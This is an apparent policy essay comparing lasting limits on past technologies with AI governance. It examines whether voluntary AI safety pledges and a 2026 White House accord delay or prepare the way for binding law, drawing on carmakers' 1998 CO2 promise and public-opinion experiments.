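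Most couples who carry a disease gene lose little from the ban, because they can screen several embryos and choose one without the disease. Scientists can still edit embryos in a dish with private money, and doctors still treat patients with gene editing that their children will not inherit. Until recently, few investors had much reason to fight the ban. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that wants to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. If such companies attract large investments, the ban will face commercial pressure that it has mostly avoided so far.

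### Five possible explanations

People often attribute lasting limits to five features: outsiders can detect a breach, few actors are involved, the activity has little commercial value, a substitute exists, and the rule doesn't depend on the people who wrote it. The four cases support some of these explanations better than others.

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear testing | CFCs | Gene-edited babies |
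|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect a breach? | Often not | Yes, unless it is small and underground | Yes, but perhaps after years | Probably not |
| Few actors? | Many laboratories, but one main funder | Yes | Few large producers | Many clinics |
| Low commercial value? | No | Yes, but high military value | No | So far |
| Another route? | Contained research, artificial genes | Underground tests, then simulation | Other chemicals | Embryo screening |
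| Has the rule outlasted its authors? | Yes, in looser form | Yes | Yes, in stricter form | Too early to tell |

The only feature all four lasting limits share is that an alternative was available. The two limits on nuclear testing are the most useful comparison, because they involved the same technology and the same main governments. The 1958 moratorium covered every kind of test and collapsed in under three years, while the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests and has lasted more than 60. Other things had also changed by 1963, including the fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis, so the underground option may not fully explain why the treaty lasted.

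An alternative to what is restricted can make a limit last, but it can also make the limit weak. CFC substitutes removed the harm because they kept food cold without destroying ozone. Underground tests avoided fallout but still let governments develop new bombs, so the arms race continued. An AI limit that let developers make the same dangerous progress in another way would probably last because it didn't stop that progress.

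Being able to detect breaches seems to matter less than one might expect, though undetected breaches may make a limit look stronger than it is. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no provisions for verification. Imperiale and Casadevall praise it because no state has demonstrably attacked another with a biological weapon since. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years. A reader could easily miss that violation in a list of treaties still in force.

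The number of actors also matters less than whether a few of them can stop the rest. Thousands of biologists could splice genes, but one agency funded most of them and could withhold the money. An AI regulator couldn't do the same, because private investors fund frontier models.

Low commercial value helps explain why the ban on gene-edited babies has met so little resistance. Limits can also succeed when a technology is worth a lot of money, as CFCs and recombinant DNA were, but it then matters more that companies have an alternative. DuPont could sell something else, and biotechnology companies soon got looser rules.

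The Montreal Protocol and the NIH guidelines both lasted, and both included a way to change their rules. The Protocol became stricter as substitutes improved, while the guidelines became looser as fears faded. The American moratorium on nuclear testing is an exception, since any president could try to end it, yet it has lasted through six presidencies.

### AI Impacts' cases and the problem of small samples

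In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked at three other technologies and found that people had held each of them back despite a large potential benefit.

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the experiments that could show whether it is safe.
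- Safety regulation made nuclear power plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.
- Researchers could have tested Covid vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have saved more than a month and many thousands of lives. Ethical norms and review boards stood in the way.

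AI Impacts concluded that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules back them up. It also noted that regulators get blamed for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something good. An AI safety agency with the same incentives could slow development effectively. People who oppose a slowdown can use these examples to argue against one, because AI Impacts thinks some of the restraint, particularly on nuclear power, was a serious mistake that led to deaths.

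In 2023, AI Impacts wrote that its biggest doubt was whether anyone was really tempted. Society would have gained from faster vaccines, but Pfizer might not have earned more. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create. AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at about $100 billion at the time. Anthropic's future spending commitments alone are now far larger than that.

None of these lists is a fair sample. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which concern for other people overcame an incentive, so it leaves out technologies that went ahead despite such concern. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and human genetic engineering as plausible further cases that the group hadn't investigated. The four limits above have the same bias, because all four succeeded. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways,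 and four cases can show at most four of them. Adding the pauses that people reversed helps, but nobody picked those at random either. The comparison can provide evidence against a claim such as "limits last only if breaches are easy to detect", but it can't show how likely a new limit is to survive.

### Does AI resemble these technologies?

The most detailed debate is about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI software is also easy to copy and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about its danger in a way they did not about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

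AI Impacts adds two practical problems. First, a nuclear reactor under construction is easy to spot, but a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Second, most older technologies did harm roughly in proportion to how much people used them. The ozone layer survived several years of illegal CFC production, whereas a single AI system that escaped control might do irreversible damage. If so, a limit on AI would have to work better than the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs did.

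The other side thinks inspectors could monitor hardware instead of software. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who studied how nuclear treaties verify compliance and concluded that AI could become about as manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on the same idea, because advanced chips are so complex that only a few companies can make them. It would also restrict some research, on the grounds that developers could find algorithms that need far less data. It cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept such restrictions, but Asilomar delayed most of the research by months, and biologists knew they would probably get to do it.

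Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because people can learn as much from failures as from successes. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could see an AI agreement that froze the current American lead the same way. The way Hatz chose the 43 works may partly explain her favorable view of the comparison, since she included only those that used nuclear history to offer lessons for AI. Someone who rejected the comparison would have had less reason to write such a work.

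*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a limit that would exempt narrow AI systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. If such systems could provide most of the medical and economic benefits that people want from AI, a limit on frontier models might resemble the one on CFCs, which had substitutes. But Amodei and others expect the largest benefits to come from much more general systems. If they are right, developers would have no good substitute.

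## Do voluntary gestures delay binding rules or prepare the way for them?

Voluntary pledges can delay a law and also supply much of its content. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut carbon dioxide emissions and fell short. A binding law followed eleven years after the promise and adopted their way of measuring progress. AI companies' safety frameworks led to state law in about two years, but legislators copied only the practice of publishing frameworks and left out the promise to stop. Whether the White House accord of September 2026 also leads to a binding law depends largely on whether its signatories expect one if they fall short.

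### How a pledge can make a law not worth the fight

An industry can prevent a law by restraining itself, even if it persuades nobody that the law is a bad idea. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), companies first decide how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether to pay for a political campaign for a stricter rule. If the companies have already done enough, the improvement from a law would be worth less than the campaign would cost, so consumers don't campaign.

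Suppose an industry does $100 million of harm to the public, and a strict law would reduce this to $20 million. If winning the law costs the public $50 million, a campaign is worthwhile because the law would prevent $80 million of harm. But if the companies voluntarily reduce the harm to just under $70 million, the law would prevent less than $50 million of further harm and is no longer worth campaigning for. The companies avoid most of the cost of the law, and the public is no worse off than if it had campaigned and won, because it saves the cost of the campaign.

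How much the companies have to do depends on how expensive the campaign would be and how likely it is to succeed.

| Cost of the campaign | Chance of winning | Companies must reduce the harm to just under |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Certain | $70 million |
| $20 million | Certain | $40 million |
| $20 million | 50% | $60 million |
| $50 million | 50% | No reduction needed |

Well-organized campaigners therefore win more concessions from companies even if no law ever passes. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence for this in the American chemical industry, where companies cut toxic releases more when membership of conservation groups grew. But the threat of a law is weaker when laws are hard to pass. In Washington, even proposals with 80% public support have been adopted less than half the time, so by this reasoning AI companies would not have to offer much.

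The benefit to the public also depends on the companies keeping their word. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment has little reason to remove it, but an AI company can quickly rewrite a policy. If the industry in the example went back to doing $100 million of harm after the campaign ended, the campaigners would have to raise the $50 million again.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economics paper that models companies, activists and regulators, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Someone who thinks most early AI laws would be bad could accept that tradeoff.

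When there is a pledge but no law, something else may have prevented the law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation* (2000) argues that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. The 2026 accord could fit this explanation, since President Trump had opposed strict AI rules long before he invited anyone to sign.

### Experiments on pledges and public support

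The model assumes that people know what they want and weigh whether it is worth pursuing. Pledges might also change what they want. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this on voters, activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). Relatively modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

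Later experiments found a much smaller effect on the public. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to resemble the US population. In one, reading about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste did not significantly change participants' support for a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles, and it did not help Coca-Cola persuade them for or against the law.

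The other experiment concerned insecticides that harm bees. Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out, or loss of support for government action, on this subject. Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to shift as possible by using real publicity from Walmart, adding praise from an environmental group and giving everyone arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

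Reading about Walmart's efforts seems to have had two opposing effects on support for a law. Readers thought the company was less likely to oppose one, which was associated with more support, but they also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide program, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points.

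*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* also found that announcing a change in corporate practice can increase support for a law requiring it, depending on people's politics. In an experiment with 2,112 people in Switzerland, *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* found that accusing companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they are, made people think self-regulation was less effective.

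Research on people's own actions found a larger effect. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Seth Werfel, a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people there and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions to tick. Those given the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017). A list with only one very easy action made no difference. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) suggests that people came to see individual effort as more important than regulation, and energy as a less pressing issue.

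The evidence for this finding is mixed. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar loss of support among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. But *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy, and only when people expect individuals rather than industry to bear the cost. The AI rules under discussion would mostly cost companies money, and people are unlikely to feel that they have done their own part because OpenAI hired an auditor.

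No published experiment seems to have tested whether people still want a law after seeing an AI company's pledge. The closest research from 2026 is about which rules people prefer. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between packages of rules. On average they preferred government to private authority, although Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

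Americans seem hard to persuade with pledges. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling firm Verasight, found that only 9.1% of adults thought the rules AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public. Both polls date from June, before the accord.

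One result in the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that a softer option can draw support away from a harder one. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the survey offered standards as an alternative. Some ban supporters will evidently accept standards instead, but almost none would accept having no rules at all, since only 6% wanted data centers with no AI rules.

So if the accord delays a law, it will probably do so by influencing officials more than voters. Malhotra and colleagues found an effect among officials, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether good works make a company more convincing when it lobbies regulators directly. A senator who believes the companies have the problem under control can block a bill that most voters want.

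### The European carmakers' promise of 1998

The average new car sold in the European Union in 1995 emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut this to 140 grams by 2008, a reduction of about 25%. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise a year later, with a 2009 deadline. The promises were part of a wider strategy that also included fuel-economy labels and taxes favoring efficient cars.

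The carmakers' promise was much more precise than most AI pledges, with a number, a deadline and an agreed laboratory test. DieselNet's *EU* also lists intermediate targets, such as 165 to 170 grams by 2004 for the Korean companies. The manufacturers had to take part in a "Major Review" based on data from 2003 and 2004, and officials published the figures. The European Commission had also warned that it would propose a law if the industry fell behind.

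To keep its promise, the industry had to cut emissions by an average of about 3.5 grams a year, but they fell by only about 2.3 grams a year, to 158 grams in 2007, according to Zemo's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. With one year left, the industry had made three-fifths of the promised reduction. At the same rate, it would have reached its target of 140 grams in about 2015.

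Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the promise. More Europeans were buying diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometer, and the European Commission (2006) thought that tax breaks for diesel fuel had helped. According to DieselNet, however, the agreements were an important cause of the switch. The target measured only carbon dioxide, so it did not account for diesel cars' higher emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are bad for the lungs.

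Officials were slow to act on the shortfall. In October 2007 Chris Davies, a British member steering a report on the subject through the European Parliament (2007), asked why there was still no proposed law "some five years after this first became evident". The Commission had decided in February to legislate. Agence Europe's *Commission to present revised CO2 emission reduction strategy for cars on Wednesday* described intense controversy before that decision, with German carmakers and the German government resisting. The regulation followed in April 2009 and set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, with fines of up to €95 per car for each gram over the limit.

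The law worked better than the promise, at least by official measurements. The official average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, but cars emitted considerably more on the road than in the laboratory, and the gap had been growing.

People who think pledges prepare the way for law can point out that the regulation used the same kind of target as the agreement and built on its monitoring. The published figures also made the failure impossible to deny. People who think pledges delay law can point to the seven years between the first signs of failure and the regulation. But a law may not have been possible in 1998. If Germany still opposed one so strongly in 2007, after years of missed progress, it might well have blocked one before the industry had tried anything. The promise probably delayed regulation in Europe by several years, but fewer than eleven.

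### From AI company policies to state law

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and two years later California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, required such frameworks from large developers. The voluntary frameworks made the law easier to pass. Legislators could require what leading companies already did, and those companies had less reason to object to a rule that would mostly burden their less careful rivals.

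But California's SB 53 works differently from Europe's car regulation, which set an average that every manufacturer had to meet. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and then requires the developer to follow it. The most demanding part of Anthropic's policy, its promise to pause, never became a legal duty. Anthropic withdrew most of that promise in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect.

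*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when Anthropic loosened its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. California's SB 53 has only partly changed this, because the state still can't reject a company's revisions to its policy.

Companies' voluntary frameworks showed California legislators what a milder law could look like, and without them the state might have ended up with no law at all. A supporter of the tougher bill that Gov. Newsom vetoed in 2024 might say the frameworks gave California a comfortable way to avoid a real limit, but the main reasons Newsom gave for his veto had nothing to do with them.

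Three years of pledges have not led to a federal statute. The pledges may have contributed to the delay, but so did a divided Congress, competition with China and an administration that preferred to cooperate with the industry.

### What the accord's sentence on future law is worth

The accord's statement that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law is almost worthless as a promise, because it has no date, no condition that would trigger a law and nobody responsible for proposing one. The carmakers knew what they had to achieve, by when, and what the Commission would do if they failed, whereas an AI company that signed the accord can't tell what would count as failure.

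Trump told reporters that he would name someone to oversee the agreement and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They also quoted Amodei saying that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

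The sentence is somewhat more useful as an argument. Six companies have agreed in writing to the accord's checks, so their lobbyists would find it awkward to tell Congress that any of those checks is unworkable. A senator could take the accord's four steps, add a definition of an independent auditor and introduce the result as a bill. Such a law would make safety checks more reliable but would not limit how fast companies develop AI.

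### Four conditions that make the difference

The European agreement and the AI pledges differ most in four respects.

| | Carmakers, 1998 | AI safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a law a credible threat? | Yes, though slow | Yes in California, weak in Congress | Weak while Trump can veto |
| Date for review? | Yes, on 2003 and 2004 data | No common date | None |
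| Published measurements? | Yes, for the whole industry | Partly, mostly by outside researchers | None required |
| Exchanged for preemption? | No | No | Not so far |

The threat of law probably matters most. It gives companies a reason to offer more and then to keep their word. A review date is useful because without one, officials have to decide when to admit that their own agreement has failed, and most put that off. Europe's review did not produce a law quickly, so a date helps only if someone is required to act on the result.

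Published measurements let outsiders show that a pledge has failed. For cars, this took one average per manufacturers' association. For AI, Wang and colleagues had to make 480 judgments to score 16 companies on their 2023 promises, and a company that dislikes its score can dispute any of the judgments behind it. The accord's auditors will report to each company's board, which does not have to publish anything.

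Preemption could turn a pledge that prepares the way for law into one that blocks stricter law. Congress might write the accord's four steps into a federal statute and forbid the states to require more. The pledge would then be binding, but the states most likely to strengthen it could no longer do so. Under Maxwell and colleagues' model, campaigners would have to win in Congress, where a campaign costs more and is less likely to succeed, so the companies could do less.

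Voters do not object to federal rules in principle. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes its own rules, and another 20% would let them do so indefinitely. Only 16% would bar states from regulating it. Even a weak federal law would meet the first group's condition for ending state regulation, so the law's content matters more than whether Congress passes one.

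### What to look for in 2027

The new Congress will provide the first good test. If committees use the accord as the starting point for a bill, and the companies that signed it support making its audits compulsory for everyone, that would be evidence that pledges prepare the way for law. The evidence would be stronger if the bill also left the states free to act and went beyond the accord, for example by letting a regulator reject an auditor.

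It would be evidence that pledges delay law if members of Congress cited the accord as their reason for voting against compulsory audits, if companies told Congress that the accord makes a law unnecessary, or if Trump gave a similar reason for a veto. A federal law that copied the accord and overrode California's and New York's rules would be hard to classify, but anyone who wants stricter limits should count it as a delay.

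Congress may well pass nothing in 2027 simply because supporters lack 60 votes in the Senate. That would reveal very little about whether the accord delayed a law, since supporters might have lacked the votes without it. A law passed in a hurry after an AI disaster would not show that the accord had prepared the way, unless legislators had copied its provisions.

Comparing bills on different subjects would be more informative. The accord covers outside audits but not early government access to new models or deadlines for reporting incidents. Bills on audits should do worse than bills on access and reporting if the accord is reducing support for law, and better if it is serving as a draft. There will be only a handful of bills to compare, and they will differ in other ways too.

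Researchers could test the effect on public opinion much more cleanly by describing the accord to a random half of a sample and asking the whole sample whether they want compulsory reviews. If 65% of people normally say yes, reliably detecting a drop of three points would take about 4,000 people in each group, several times the sample of a typical national poll. A separate survey of congressional staff would be harder to arrange but more useful, since officials are the people the accord is most likely to have reassured.
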